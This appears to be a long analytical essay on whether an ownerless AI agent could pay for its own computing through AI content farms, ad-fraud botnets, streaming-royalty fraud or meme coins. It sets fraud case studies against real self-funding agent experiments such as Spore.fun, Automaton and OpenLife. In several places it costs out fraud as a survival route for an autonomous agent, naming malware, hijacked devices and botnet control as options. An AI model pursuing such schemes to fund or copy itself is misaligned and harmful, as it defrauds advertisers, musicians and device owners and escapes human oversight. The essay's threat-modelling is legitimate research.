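In 2024 a journalist at 404 Media paid $365.63 for an automated news site that published 53 articles in one day. 404 Media also found 471 sellers on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelancers, who offered "automated news" websites, some for as little as $10. These low prices suggest that the sites are not scarce. However, they come without readers, and farm operators go to much more trouble to get those.

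Search engines send visitors for free, but a site can appear in many search results and get few visits. A site owner writing on longform.social reports that on the site's best day, it appeared 11,163 times in Google's results and got 15 clicks. At half a cent a view, those clicks would earn 7.5 cents. The next day it appeared 315 times and got no clicks. This is a single anecdote, as is the blog agent's $200 week, but people selling guides to easy money have little reason to publish failures like this site's.

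The same owner first suspected that Google was penalising AI content, but later blamed their own mistakes and a change to Google's ranking system. The post cites a study of 600,000 high-ranking pages by Ahrefs, a company that sells search data. It found that 86.5% of the pages contained some AI-generated text, and that the amount had almost no relationship to how high a page ranked. If that is right, AI writing neither keeps a page out of the results nor gives it an advantage over millions of others.

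Recommendation feeds can deliver far more people at once. Google Discover, for example, shows a personalised list of stories on Android phones and in new Chrome tabs, so readers don't have to search. *Satori Threat Intelligence Alert*, by Abel, Parthasarathy and colleagues at the security company HUMAN, describes a scheme they call Pushpaganda that depended on this feed. The Hacker News (2026) reported their findings in April. The operators set up 113 domains and filled them with AI-generated stories about government payments and impossibly good cheap phones, and these stories then appeared in people's feeds.

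The operators also brought readers back by asking for permission to send notifications, then sending alarming ones, such as fake arrest warrants, that led to more of their pages. Some pages kept loading others in background tabs. HUMAN counts the resulting ad views as invalid, even though they came from real people's phones, because those people had no interest in what the pages offered.

In its busiest week Pushpaganda produced about 240 million bid requests, but the number of ads sold could be far lower, and HUMAN gives no income figure. If advertisers had bought one slot in ten at $2 per thousand, the operators would have received $48,000 that week, or about $425 a domain. At one slot in a hundred, they would have received $4,800, or about $42 a domain. Either total would cover a modest agent's $168 weekly computing bill many times over. But HUMAN doesn't know whether the operators got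 into Google's Discover feed by manipulating Google's rankings or by paying for placement. If they paid, placement could have used up most of the income. Google has since changed Discover to keep such stories out, so a newcomer couldn't simply repeat the method.

Operators can also take over an audience that somebody else built. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* reports that many of AutoBait's domains had belonged to legitimate sites whose owners let the registration lapse, and one to a financial blogger who died. These domains come with old links, a history that search engines recognise and some remaining visitors. Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck* describes a WIRED investigation that found one entrepreneur in Serbia running more than 2,000 sites of this kind, including the former site of the Hong Kong newspaper Apple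 Daily.

Brown Brothers Media went further and bought struggling news sites that were still operating. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that the company turned them into AI content mills, which often appeared at the very top of Google News' personalised page. Most of its traffic seemed to come from Google. The company halted publishing after the article exposed it. It could generate any number of articles for almost nothing, but it still thought it worth buying whole publications to get them read.

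An old domain can also earn money without readers. Some of the operators Manach studied sell links to other website owners, who hope the links will raise their own sites in search results. This might suit an agent well, since the customers would pay it directly. But the price depends on the linking site's standing with search engines, which a new site lacks.

Operators can also buy ads to attract visitors, which is called traffic arbitrage. It is profitable when a visitor brings in more money than the operator spent to attract them. In a hypothetical example, a farm pays 2 cents for a visitor and earns half a cent per page viewed. It loses half a cent if the visitor views three pages and makes a cent if they view six. Operators therefore have a good reason to split an article into many pages, such as 56 slides.

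DoubleVerify found networks that used ads for AI "girlfriends" to send people to pages full of sponsored search results. Digiday reports that the networks drew over 2 million visits a month in early 2026 and that DoubleVerify thinks one of them could bring in low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. This is the closest thing to an income figure for a network of AI-made websites. At $200,000 a year, a network would gross about $550 a day, or 23 times the $24 a modest agent spends on computing. The network has to pay for its ads out of that revenue. If ads took 90% of it, $55 a day would remain, and if they took 96%, the remainder would not cover the agent's computing costs.

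Buying visitors also changes what an agent needs to break even. An agent that relies on search can wait for readers at little cost, while one that buys traffic has to spend money every day before it can measure what the visitors are worth, so a bad week can wipe out its reserves. Some sites buy bot traffic instead of human visitors, which is a form of ad fraud and has its own costs.

### Why cheap entry erodes profit

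If a farm finds a cheap source of readers, others can copy it. The clearest account of how such copying affects earnings is a study of phishing, the use of fake emails and websites to steal passwords. In *A Profitless Endeavor*, Herley and Florêncio (2008) argued that phishing pays badly for the same reason that fishing often does: anyone can join in, and everyone draws on the same limited stock.

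In their model, E is the total effort of all phishers and H(E) is the total amount they steal over some period. Each unit of effort costs a, which includes what the phisher could have earned doing something else. The average return on a unit of effort is H(E)/E. While this is greater than a, phishing pays better than the alternatives, so newcomers arrive and existing phishers do more. They stop when

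H(E)/E = a

At that point, total income equals total cost, and the average phisher earns no more than they would in another available job. Beyond a certain level of effort, the total amount stolen also falls, because victims have less left to steal and guard it more carefully. Herley and Florêncio call this a tragedy of the commons, the overuse of a resource that nobody can stop others from using.

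Suppose somebody then invents a method that lowers the cost from a to b. The inventor profits for a while, but as others adopt the method, effort grows and the average return falls until it equals b. Automation therefore makes phishing easier but not more profitable in the long run.

In a hypothetical market for AI content sites, the average site earns $100 a day minus 10 cents for every site in the market. New sites keep entering until the average site earns only enough to cover its costs, including the value of its owner's time.

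| Daily cost of running a site | Number of sites when entry stops | Average daily income per site | Daily income of all sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 600 | $40 | $24,000 |
| $24 | 760 | $24 | $18,240 |
| $4 | 960 | $4 | $3,840 |

Cutting the cost by 90% brings in 60% more sites, but all the sites together earn 84% less. By this reasoning, the rapid growth of DeepSee's list of AI slop domains is not evidence that the business is getting more profitable. Herley and Florêncio similarly interpret rising phishing activity as a sign that phishers were working harder for less. If advertisers' total spending on AI slop had stayed the same while DeepSee's count rose from 96,791 to 221,194, average income per domain would have fallen by 56%. Nobody has published the spending figures, and some of the growth in the count may come from better detection.

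Herley and Florêncio put annual US phishing losses at $61 million, about a fiftieth of a widely quoted survey figure, and warned that their estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. Another study counted about 113,000 participants in one underground market. Dividing the losses among them gives about $540 each a year, while the computing alone for a $1-an-hour agent costs $8,760. The loss estimate and the participant count come from different populations, so this is only a rough check, but an active phisher could still earn far too little to pay for such an agent.

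The comparison with content farms is not exact, because readers' attention recovers faster than stolen money is replaced. More importantly, entry is cheap only for the part of the business that AI has automated. Anyone can start a site, but only one operator can own a particular domain with existing readers, such as Apple Daily's old one. Herley and Florêncio accept that profits can survive where something keeps newcomers out, and control of an unusual source of readers would do that. But if several operators bid for a good domain, its price will rise until the seller receives most of the expected profit, and an agent with only $200 would be outbid.

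### Could an agent stay where a person would quit?

The usual reply is that an agent needs to earn only its running costs, so it could stay in a market after every human has left. Moriarty (2009) made a similar point about Herley and Florêncio's paper in a mailing-list post, *Re*, objecting that in many developing countries a person can live quite well on less than the US minimum wage.

Herley and Florêncio's model already accounts for differences in cost. They say that people who could earn little elsewhere will drive out those who could earn more, and the return will settle at the lower cost. An agent with even lower costs could outlast people, but only until rivals with equally low costs arrived.

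Those rivals may already exist. A person who wants to make $200 a day from 50 sites, about the average for Manach's operators, needs only $4 a day from each. An agent that spends $24 a day on computing would have to run at least six sites on that budget to compete. If it could run 50, its computing would cost 48 cents a day per site, and it could easily undercut the person.

But a human owner can use the same agent. Suppose the owner spends an hour a week supervising it and values that hour at $25. Across 50 sites, this adds about 7 cents per site per day, which is the ownerless agent's entire cost advantage. That advantage disappears if the owner's work raises each site's daily income by more than 7 cents, for example by getting a suspended account restored or finding a good domain. An hour of competent help each week is probably worth more than $25 to a farm of that size.

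People also stay in markets that lose them money. Herley and Florêncio give gambling and poor information as reasons. A phisher who hears about easy money may assume that he will soon succeed, and enough hopeful newcomers can push phishers' total income below their total costs. Herley and Florêncio suggest that experienced phishers then make more money by selling tools to beginners than by phishing. The Fiverr sellers who promise "100% insured revenue" from a $10 website look a lot like these tool sellers.

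A self-funding agent has no other income, so it can't lose $5 a day on a content farm for a year, as a hobbyist with a salary can. It could therefore be the first to leave a market full of hopeful amateurs.

Uneven income makes this worse. If 100 agents run one site each, and one site earns $2,400 a day while the other 99 earn nothing, the average is $24 a day. The group breaks even, but 99 agents run out of money. An operator who owned all 100 sites would survive by using the successful site's income to pay for the rest. A single agent could do the same by running many sites, if its starting money lasts until one succeeds.

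The reply is strongest for a niche too small to attract competitors, such as a reference site on an obscure subject. An API-only agent could write the pages once and then pay only a few dollars a month for hosting. But a site that small would leave the agent little money to copy itself.

### What data would settle the question

Advertising companies hold the most useful records. Google, for example, records what it pays each website and YouTube channel. If it published the monthly payments for a random sample of the sites on NewsGuard's list, including those that earn nothing, researchers could see what an ordinary farm earns. The median would be more informative than the average, which a few very successful sites could dominate.

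Payments to operators show only what content farms earn. To work out whether they make a profit, researchers would also need to know what operators spend on content, domains, bought traffic and replacement accounts, and how many hours they work. Court cases mostly cover large schemes, so a survey of small operators would help.

An experiment could measure earnings and costs directly. Researchers could give 100 agents the same starting money, have each run a clearly labelled and lawful website, and let them spend only what they earn after that. They would record every cost and every time a person had to step in, and keep the failures in the results. The experiment should run for at least a year, because a site can do well for a few weeks before a search engine changes how it ranks pages.

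Abandoned farms would be even better evidence. Some operators must have stopped logging in while their software went on publishing. Hosting companies and ad platforms could check how long these sites kept earning and whether the income covered their bills. If many lasted a year, the low-bar view would have strong support. If most failed within weeks of the last login, the operator's occasional hour of work mattered more than it seemed.

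## Where does ad fraud get its fake audience, and what does it earn?

A content farm's main expense is attracting readers. Ad fraud operators instead spend money on getting devices that can imitate readers. They mostly use other people's devices, whose owners unknowingly pay for the hardware, electricity and internet connection. Estimates of what one device earns for the operator range from well under a cent to more than a dollar a day. The higher estimates use assumed prices, because outsiders almost never see what operators receive.

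### Why the visitors need to look like households

A website owner could use a rented server to click on the site's own ads. At 10 cents a click, 240 clicks a day would pay for $24 of computing. But advertising companies check where clicks come from, and ordinary readers don't click 240 ads a day from a data centre. Ten clicks from each of 24 homes would look much more like a real audience. *Characterizing Large-Scale Click Fraud in ZeroAccess* (Pearce, Dave and colleagues, 2014) explains that ad companies could by then easily detect hired clickers and simple scripts, and that more advanced fraudsters were using botnets of infected home computers.

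Intermediaries can keep much of what the advertiser pays. Pearce and colleagues report that a search engine typically keeps 30% of the revenue from ads it sells and pays 70% to the publisher. That publisher may pass ads on to smaller sites and keep a share of their income too. The researchers found chains of up to 13 web domains between a click and the advertiser. If three companies in a chain each kept 30% of what they received, a 10-cent click would earn the last site 3.4 cents. The site would then need about 700 clicks to earn $24, instead of the 240 it would need if it received the full 10 cents.

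These chains also help hide the fraud. The search engine may never learn which small site a click came from, and every company along the way earns more when clicks increase.

Fake visitors lower the price of a click even if nobody identifies them as fake. Ad companies track how often a publisher's visitors go on to buy something, and pay less per click when few of them do. Pearce and colleagues give the example of two sites that each send an advertiser 100 real visitors, ten of whom buy something. If one site adds 100 fake clicks, its share of buyers falls from 10% to 5%, and the ad company halves its price per click. The site then gets half the price for twice as many clicks, so it earns the same as before. Real discounts are less precise, because otherwise click fraud would have died out.

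### How Fengwo runs its websites and their visitors

*The Fuyao Enterprise*, by Pedro Falé of the security firm Bitsight, is the best recent description of a large ad fraud scheme. It traces a network of AI-written websites and fake visitors to Zhejiang Fengwo IoT Technology, a Chinese company founded in 2019. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported the findings in July.

The visitors are cheap Android boxes that people plug into their televisions to stream video. Bitsight had registered an expired web address to which boxes from one brand, H96, still sent reports. Many of the devices were identified in the reports as phones but had TV software installed, and the same two apps appeared on them repeatedly. Falé concludes that the boxes came with Fengwo's apps preinstalled, probably through a distributor, a reseller or a modified version of the operating system.

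While the television is off, Fengwo's servers can make a box open one of the company's websites, move around it and click on ads. While the television is on, the box usually works as a residential proxy, a service that sends other people's traffic through a household's internet connection. Falé thinks the company keeps the two jobs apart because clicking ads takes more computing power and might disrupt the video.

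Falé found 144 websites belonging to the operators. The sites cover subjects such as finance, health and food, and publish new articles daily. To collect the advertising money, the operators opened accounts with Google AdSense, Taboola and other ad companies in the names of individuals and shell companies, mostly in Hong Kong and Singapore. Falé sorted the sites into seven groups by who received the money. When an ad company flags a site, the operators replace it with a new one.

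Much of the daily work needs little skill. Staff assemble the boxes' instructions by dragging blocks in an editor based on Blockly, a Google tool used in many children's coding lessons. One Fengwo developer wrote that only a few highly skilled developers were needed to build the templates, "greatly reducing the company's operating costs". Bitsight's researchers captured about 166 sets of instructions, and about 109 of these were each for a single website, so adding a site still seems to take somebody some work.

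The boxes use a small image-recognition model to find ads on a page. Fengwo's developers also wrote code to have a much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, decide where to click, but seem to have abandoned it. Falé doesn't give a reason, though cost could be one, even at today's prices. One of Bitsight's test devices received about 30 tasks in 28 hours, or 26 a day. If each task took five steps, and a language model read 2,000 tokens and wrote 100 at each step, Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost 2.5 cents a task, or 65 cents a day for each box. Claude Fable 5.2 would cost $2.60 a day, about twice what Falé thinks a box earns.

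So an AI agent would do better to write simple programs that click and let them run unattended than to do the clicking itself.

### What one TV box earns

Falé estimates that each box earns $1.25 a day, assuming it clicks ten ads at 10 cents each and earns another 25 cents from ad views. About 38,000 boxes reported to Bitsight's address in one day, so at that rate the whole network would earn $47,500 a day. KrebsOnSecurity rounds this to "close to $50,000 a day".

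Dividing $50,000 by 38,000 boxes gives $1.32 a box per day. This adds no evidence about what a box earns, because Falé started from $1.25 a box and Krebs rounded the total. At $1.32, about 18 boxes would cover a modest agent's $24 daily computing bill.

Falé accepts that ad companies might reject 30% to 40% of the clicks and that only 70% of the ad slots might fill. Together, these reductions would lower income to between 53 and 61 cents a box, so the agent would need 40 to 46 boxes.

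The number of boxes is uncertain too. Bitsight counted the hardware addresses that devices reported, and a box that changes its claimed identity could be counted more than once. But the web address received reports only from older models of one brand, so Fengwo may have many boxes that Bitsight couldn't see. Fengwo advertises "over 120,000 AI digital humans" for rent, which Falé suspects may be a disguised way of describing the boxes. On that assumption, he estimates the income at about $150,000 a day.

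Some of the 38,000 boxes may not have clicked on any ads. A quarter of them appeared in Bitsight's records of residential proxies within a week, and more than 90% of those had only the app that runs the proxy. This suggests that perhaps a fifth of the boxes did no ad fraud. The operators probably still earned money from them by selling the proxy connections, but the $47,500 doesn't include this income.

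It also leaves out nearly all of Fengwo's costs, including staff, servers, shell companies and the price of getting its apps onto the boxes. Suppose a distributor charges $5 a box to install the software. A box earning 60 cents a day would cover that in just over eight days, and 40 boxes would cost $200. But a distributor has little reason to negotiate over 40 boxes. An order of 10,000 would cost $50,000, which a company can raise but an agent can't if its only income is $24 a day.

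### A better-measured botnet

Pearce and colleagues had an ad company's own click records, which Falé lacked. They studied ZeroAccess, a botnet that included an estimated 1.9 million home computers in August 2013 and earned money mainly from click fraud. Some of its software clicked on ads out of sight, and some sent search engine users to an advertiser's site instead of the page they had chosen.

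A police operation gave the researchers a way to recognise ZeroAccess's clicks. On 5 December 2013, Microsoft and Europol, the EU's police agency, seized the servers that controlled what the infected computers clicked. Clicks from some sellers of web traffic stopped almost at once, and some resumed a few hours later when the botnet's operators sent new instructions. The researchers combined these changes with lists of infected computers' addresses to identify 54 sellers whose traffic came mostly from ZeroAccess.

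They then worked up to an estimate for the whole botnet:

- The 54 sellers sent the ad company more than 100,000 clicks a day.
- The researchers doubled this to 200,000, because many smaller sellers looked suspicious but sent too few clicks to judge.
- They collected 1,766 ad links from the botnet and found that 367, about one in five, went through this ad company. They therefore multiplied by five to cover the others, giving 1 million clicks a day.
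- The ad company valued such clicks at 10 to 30 cents each after its discount for poor traffic. At 10 cents, advertisers were losing about $100,000 a day.

Only the first step of the estimate is well supported. That step alone would put the loss at about $10,000 a day, while a million clicks at 30 cents each would put it at $300,000. Pearce and colleagues call their figure a "best guess" and say they couldn't tell how much of the money reached the botnet's owners.

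A total of $100,000 a day across 1.9 million computers is about 5 cents per computer, so an agent would need about 456 computers to raise $24 a day. If intermediaries kept the same share as in the three-company chain above, each computer would earn its operator 1.8 cents a day, and the agent would need about 1,330.

Both studies use a price of 10 cents a click, so most of the difference between $1.25 and 5 cents comes from how often each device clicks. Falé assumes ten clicks a day, while Pearce and colleagues' estimate works out to one every two days. Fengwo's devices may be more active, as the 26 tasks a day suggest. But to reach ten clicks a day, a device would have to click an ad in about two of every five tasks. Real readers click far less often, and an ad company could see the difference in its own records.

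### Why estimates can exceed court figures

The gap between an estimate and a court figure can be large, as it was for a scheme called Methbot. It used rented servers instead of hijacked devices, and its Russian operators registered the servers' internet addresses to look like home addresses. The servers loaded video ads on fake copies of well-known websites.

In December 2016 White Ops, the security firm now called HUMAN Security, estimated that Methbot was making $3 million to $5 million a day. When US prosecutors brought charges two years later, they alleged that businesses had paid more than $7 million for Methbot's fake views between September 2014 and December 2016. At the low end of White Ops' estimate, Methbot would have made that much in less than two and a half days. A court later ordered the scheme's leader, Aleksandr Zhukov, to forfeit about $3.8 million, roughly one day's income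 by White Ops' estimate.

Timing could explain some of the gap, since White Ops was describing Methbot near its peak. But even if businesses had paid the whole $7 million in the last 90 days, the average would be about $78,000 a day, and White Ops' lower figure is nearly 40 times that.

Security firms see the fake traffic but usually not the payments. White Ops estimated Methbot's income by multiplying the video ad views it attributed to Methbot by an average price for such ads. This method overstates income if some slots go unsold or exchanges reject some views. A firm that sells fraud protection also has a commercial reason to choose the higher of two plausible prices, and a larger estimate gets more press coverage.

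Prosecutors have the opposite incentive. They have to prove their figure, so they may leave out payments they can't trace or that went through companies abroad. Methbot's true income was probably above $7 million, but it is unlikely to have been near $3 million a day for long.

Some security firms' estimates are closer to other evidence. Pearce and colleagues note that Sophos had put ZeroAccess's click fraud at up to $2.7 million a month, or $90,000 a day. This is close to their own result, although neither group had records of what the operators received.

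Falé's calculation for Fengwo uses the same method as White Ops' estimate, but with a much lower price for ad views. If Falé's result were 40 times too high, a box would earn about 3 cents a day, similar to a ZeroAccess computer, and an agent would need nearly 770 boxes.

### Does Trapdoor already fund itself?

The operators of Trapdoor, an Android scheme, found their devices through advertising, whereas Fengwo's boxes came through a supplier and ZeroAccess's computers through malware. HUMAN Security's *HUMAN’s Satori Researchers Identify and Disrupt Multi-Layered Ad Fraud and Malvertising Scheme* (2026) describes 455 malicious apps, which people downloaded more than 24 million times, and 183 websites that the operators controlled.

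Someone installs an app that looks useful, and it shows them ads that lead to more of the operators' apps. These extra apps load ads on the operators' websites, out of the user's sight, and the income can pay for advertising that brings in more people. HUMAN's chief information security officer calls this "a self-funding pipeline for malvertising and ad fraud". Malvertising is advertising that spreads malicious software. Several other schemes, including the BADBOX 2.0 botnet, also made their money through websites like these.

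Whether such a loop can keep going depends on what a device earns before it is lost. Let r be the income from one device per day, L the number of days it keeps earning, and c the cost of the advertising that brings in one new device. Each dollar spent on advertising then returns

rL / c

dollars. Above 1 the network can grow on its own income, and below 1 it shrinks unless somebody adds money.

HUMAN publishes none of these three numbers, but it does report that Trapdoor produced 480 million bid requests a day at its peak, or 20 for each download. If advertisers bought one slot in ten at $2 per thousand, that would be $96,000 a day, or 0.4 cents per download. If the advertising needed to gain each device cost 20 cents, also an assumption, a device would have to earn money for 50 days to pay for its replacement. Each dollar of advertising would bring back 60 cents if Google removed the apps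 after 30 days, and two dollars if it removed them after 100.

Real devices probably earned more than this, because many people who downloaded an app must have deleted it long before the peak. But the calculation shows how much the loop depends on how quickly the fraud is detected. Google has now removed every app that HUMAN identified, which cuts L for new devices to zero until the operators publish different apps.

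Trapdoor could therefore pay for its own growth, as any profitable company that advertises can, but it still needed its operators. They presumably developed the apps, opened accounts on Google's app store, set up the websites and arranged to be paid. If they had stopped working on it, the installed apps might have kept loading ads for a while, but HUMAN describes nothing that would have replaced the apps after Google removed them.

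Trapdoor also needs less revenue to break even, because its users' devices do most of the computing. An AI agent running a similar scheme would have to pay for advertising, websites and its own model use out of the same 0.4 cents a device.

### Fake listeners and AI-made songs

The most complete figures come from music. Michael Smith, a musician in North Carolina, used automated accounts to play songs he owned on services such as Spotify and Apple Music, and collected the royalties. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), quotes Smith's emails about what the scheme earned.

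The fraud works because a subscription has a fixed price, while royalties depend on the number of plays. A streaming service sets aside part of its revenue for royalties and divides it in proportion to plays. Suppose a small service has 100 subscribers who pay $10 a month and play 500 songs each, and it sets aside 70% of its revenue. It divides $700 among 50,000 plays, at 1.4 cents each. Then a fake subscriber joins, pays $10 and plays 19,000 songs. The service now divides $707 among 69,000 plays, at about 1 cent each. The songs the fake subscriber plays earn about $195, nearly all of which comes out of other musicians' royalties.

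In October 2017 Smith emailed himself a plan. He had 52 accounts with cloud computing services, each running 20 fake listeners, for a total of 1,040. He expected each listener to play 636 songs a day and each play to earn half a cent:

1,040 × 636 × $0.005 = $3,307.20 a day

That is $3.18 a day per fake listener, or about $1.2 million a year in total. To reach 636 plays, a listener would have to play a song every 2 minutes and 16 seconds, day and night.

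In a February 2024 email, Smith boasted of more than 4 billion plays and $12 million in royalties since 2019. That is about 0.3 cents a play, so a fake listener playing 636 songs a day would have earned about $1.91 a day instead of the planned $3.18. The plays averaged about 2.1 million a day, which would take some 3,400 fake listeners running constantly. This is consistent with the indictment's maximum of 10,000 active accounts. At $1.91 each, 13 fake listeners would cover an agent's $24 a day.

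Smith needed a huge number of songs because a few with enormous play counts would have drawn attention. He tried a music publicist's catalogue and sold fake plays to other musicians, but neither gave him enough songs. From 2018 the head of an AI music company supplied him with thousands of songs a week, and eventually hundreds of thousands in total. Smith gave them randomly generated titles and artist names, such as "Zygotic Washstands" and "Calm Baseball".

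AI solved Smith's supply problem, but he still paid people abroad and in the United States to do the extensive data entry needed to sign up thousands of accounts. The AI company was to receive the greater of $2,000 a month or 15% of the revenue. By June 2019 Smith was reporting income of about $110,000 a month and paying 10% each to the company's head and a music promoter.

Between about 2020 and 2023, he moved $1.3 million of royalties into a bank account and used it to fund the debit cards that paid for the fake listeners' subscriptions. This reinvestment is better documented than Trapdoor's, and it was very profitable. If a family plan costs $15 a month and covers six listeners, each listener costs about 8 cents and earns $1.91 a day. Part of the difference would have gone to cloud computing, partners and sign-up workers.

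Companies noticed the fraud long before Smith's arrest. A distributor, which places musicians' songs on the streaming services, questioned one of his songs in March 2018 and planned to remove all his releases that October. A streaming service also noticed the fraud in 2019. Each time, Smith denied everything and asked for an appeal, and he kept the scheme going until 2024.

In March 2026, Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. He received an 18-month prison sentence on 6 October (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years (Cooke, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, 2026).

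The largest total in the Smith case is about 50% higher than the smallest. Smith boasted of $12 million, and the indictment alleged more than $10 million. *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million* (Help Net Security) reports that he agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, and *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (Compton, 2026) gives the total after sentencing as more than $8 million. The forfeiture is the most reliable figure because both sides agreed to it. It would pay a $1-an-hour agent's computing bill for more than 900 years. White Ops' estimate for Methbot was hundreds of times larger than the average implied by the Methbot court figures, but the Smith figures are all of the same order, probably because they come from royalty records rather than a count of fake plays.

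### How much of this could an AI agent do?

If only the income per device mattered, an agent would need a very small scheme.

| Scheme | Income per device or account per day | Basis | Number needed for $24 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's 2017 plan | $3.18 | Royalties he expected | 8 |
| Smith, 2019 to 2024 | $1.91 | His own totals, at 636 plays a day | 13 |
| Fengwo, as KrebsOnSecurity reports it | $1.32 | Assumed clicks and prices | About 18 |
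| Fengwo, with rejected clicks and unsold slots | $0.53 to $0.61 | Assumed clicks and prices | 40 to 46 |
| ZeroAccess | $0.05 | Advertisers' estimated losses | 456 |
| Trapdoor | $0.004 | Assumed sales, divided by all downloads | 6,000 |

Judging by the table, fake listeners seem a better prospect for an agent than fake readers, because the agent could pay for them by subscription without hijacking anything. But Smith's figures end in early 2024, and a newcomer might earn less per play today.

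An agent could already do most of the office work. It could write the articles, and probably the sets of instructions that Fengwo's staff assemble from blocks. It could open accounts on services that don't require proof of identity, track which sites are earning, and answer a distributor's complaints at least as fluently as Smith did. But a human operator could use an agent to make the same savings, so they don't give an ownerless agent any advantage.

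Getting the devices is much harder. Fengwo probably needed a business relationship with someone in the hardware trade. Trapdoor needed money for advertising and a steady supply of app store accounts. Malware is the route most open to an agent, because finding and exploiting security flaws is software work. But ZeroAccess's operators spent years rebuilding their botnet and changing how it made money. At 5 cents a computer, even a few hundred infections would barely pay for a modest agent.

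An agent could instead rent household connections from a residential proxy service, but the price would probably be too high. Pearce and colleagues once saw an infected computer use about 50 megabytes an hour for clicking ads, or 1.2 gigabytes a day. At $2 a gigabyte, that much proxy traffic would cost $2.40 a day, nearly twice the most optimistic estimate of what a Fengwo box earns. Anyone who controls many devices also knows roughly what the devices can earn from ad fraud, and has no reason to rent them out for less.

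The other obstacle is collecting the money. Fengwo's operators had shell companies, and Smith had a bank account and contracts with distributors. An agent would need substitutes for these, or a person willing to set them up in their own name.

The closest thing to a test of whether such a scheme can run unattended came after the police operation against ZeroAccess. Its operators restarted the clicking within hours of the seizure, but the next day they sent out software that stopped it and contained the words "WHITE FLAG". For the next three and a half months, the infected computers stayed in contact with one another but didn't click on anything. In March 2014 the operators sent new instructions, and the computers resumed clicking. The botnet had survived without its operators, but it earned nothing from click fraud until they returned. An agent could have sent those instructions, but it would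 still have needed someone at the other end of the chain of ad companies to receive the money.

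## What have AI agents earned on their own?

No published case shows an AI agent covering its costs for long with work it found itself. A few agents have raised tens of thousands of dollars or more from gifts and cryptocurrency speculation. Agents that tried to sell their work mostly earned less than a dollar a day. Models have become much better at the work itself over the past year, so finding customers and getting paid are now bigger obstacles than they were.

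### Agents that live on cryptocurrency

The AI researcher Andy Ayrey started Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own X account, as performance art. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) reports that the bot asked for and received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. That would pay a modest agent's $24 daily computing bill for more than five and a half years. But it was a single payment to a famous bot, and other agents can't count on getting one.

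GOAT, a meme coin linked to the bot, later peaked at a value of $1 billion. Hu and Rong say the bot issued it, although news reports at the time said that an anonymous user created the coin and the bot promoted it. The $1 billion was the latest price multiplied by the number of coins, not income. An agent can spend only what it gets from selling the coins it holds, and selling many at once lowers the price.

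Spore.fun tried to support a family of agents this way. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which rents out secure computing, launched it in December 2024. Each agent issued its own meme coin, promoted it on X and was supposed to pay Phala for computing out of the proceeds. An agent whose coin reached a total value of $500,000 could create offspring with slightly different settings. One whose coin didn't reach that value within a set time, such as 14 days, had to delete itself.

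The original agent had 13 descendants over four generations. By 18 May 2025 all of them were gone, and the original had $114,072 in its wallet, enough for 13 years at $24 a day. Hu and Rong don't report what it spent on computing or how much of the balance was in its own coin. Phala's team was selling computing to its own experiment, so an outsider couldn't easily tell whether the agent was paying a normal price.

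People did a lot to keep the experiment going. Trading bots known as snipers watched the wallets that paid for new launches and bought each new coin the moment it appeared, leaving little for ordinary buyers. In response, the developers rewrote the launch procedure twice. They first spread the money over seven trial coins and kept the one that snipers had bought least. They later had the agent abandon any launch that looked suspicious and publish a coin's address only once the buying looked natural. The developers could also shut down any agent with a switch.

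Selling a coin is less likely to give an agent a lasting income than selling something clients can use and may buy again, such as logo design. People who buy an agent's coin make money only if later buyers pay more, so the agent's income stops when new buyers stop arriving. Spore.fun's first two offspring, Adam and Eve, attracted a rush of speculators almost immediately, but neither they nor any later descendant lasted five months.

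An agent that raised enough money during a craze could still pay its running costs from savings for years. Speculation might support a few famous agents, but it is a poor way to fund the growing population of copies that Segerie worries about, because each copy would need its own crowd of buyers.

### Automaton and its missing accounts

Conway Research's Automaton, released in February 2026, is meant to earn money by providing services. BestHub's *Automaton* describes the intended cycle, in which the agent finds something people want, sets up a service on a rented server, collects payment in cryptocurrency and uses it to buy more computing. If the agent can't pay for computing, it stops running.

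More than 18,000 agents registered within days of the launch, but nobody seems to have published how many covered their costs. A registration doesn't show that an agent found a customer, or even that it ran for long. If each agent needed $24 a day, together they would have had to earn more than $432,000 a day.

Fortune Cat, an agent on Conway's cloud service, reports in *Surviving as an AI Agent* that it has run for more than 230 hours and has about $7.61 of credit left. At $1 an hour, that would last less than eight hours. The balance doesn't show whether the agent earned any of the money or its owner supplied it all.

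Automaton's creator, Sigil Wen, presented it as the first AI that could earn its own existence, improve itself and replicate without a human. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied, "Bro, this is wrong." CryptoRank reports that one of Buterin's main concerns was the project's claim to sovereignty. That concern seems justified, because an Automaton agent gets both its server and its access to leading models through Conway's service, and Conway could cut it off however much money it had.

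### Six agents with $600 each

OpenLife, a Japanese research project, published much fuller records. The researchers gave six agents $600 each and no assigned task, and let them run until the money was gone (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026, *OpenLife*). None of the agents earned enough to keep going. From 9 May the researchers paid them an allowance of $15 a day.

The researchers also opened accounts for the agents, repaired failures and made changes the agents requested. In mid-June, an agent called sami earned $5 when a stranger bought its book of essays. This was the first money an agent earned outside an assigned task.

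On the agent's own blog, samiopenlife reports another $50 in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*. The money came from a single contract to build a bot for an early client, and no income followed for more than two months. The $2,370 seems to be just a $30 daily budget multiplied by 79 days. The $600 and the later allowance that Masumori and colleagues describe would come to only about $1,100 over the same period. Depending on which figure is right, sami earned about 2% or 5% of what it cost.

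The agent had trouble finding customers. The developer site dev.to banned its account after about 30 days of regular articles, and a Japanese equivalent, Zenn, suspended it. Another site limited how often it could post. One marketplace for agents rejected all its bids, and another never produced any jobs. Only the bans are evidence for the countermeasures view, since the rejected bids suggest that few people wanted to hire the agent.

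The agents also wasted money. At first sami woke up every five minutes, which cost a few cents each time, and it spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. At 5 cents per wake-up, that schedule would cost $14.40 a day before the agent did any work.

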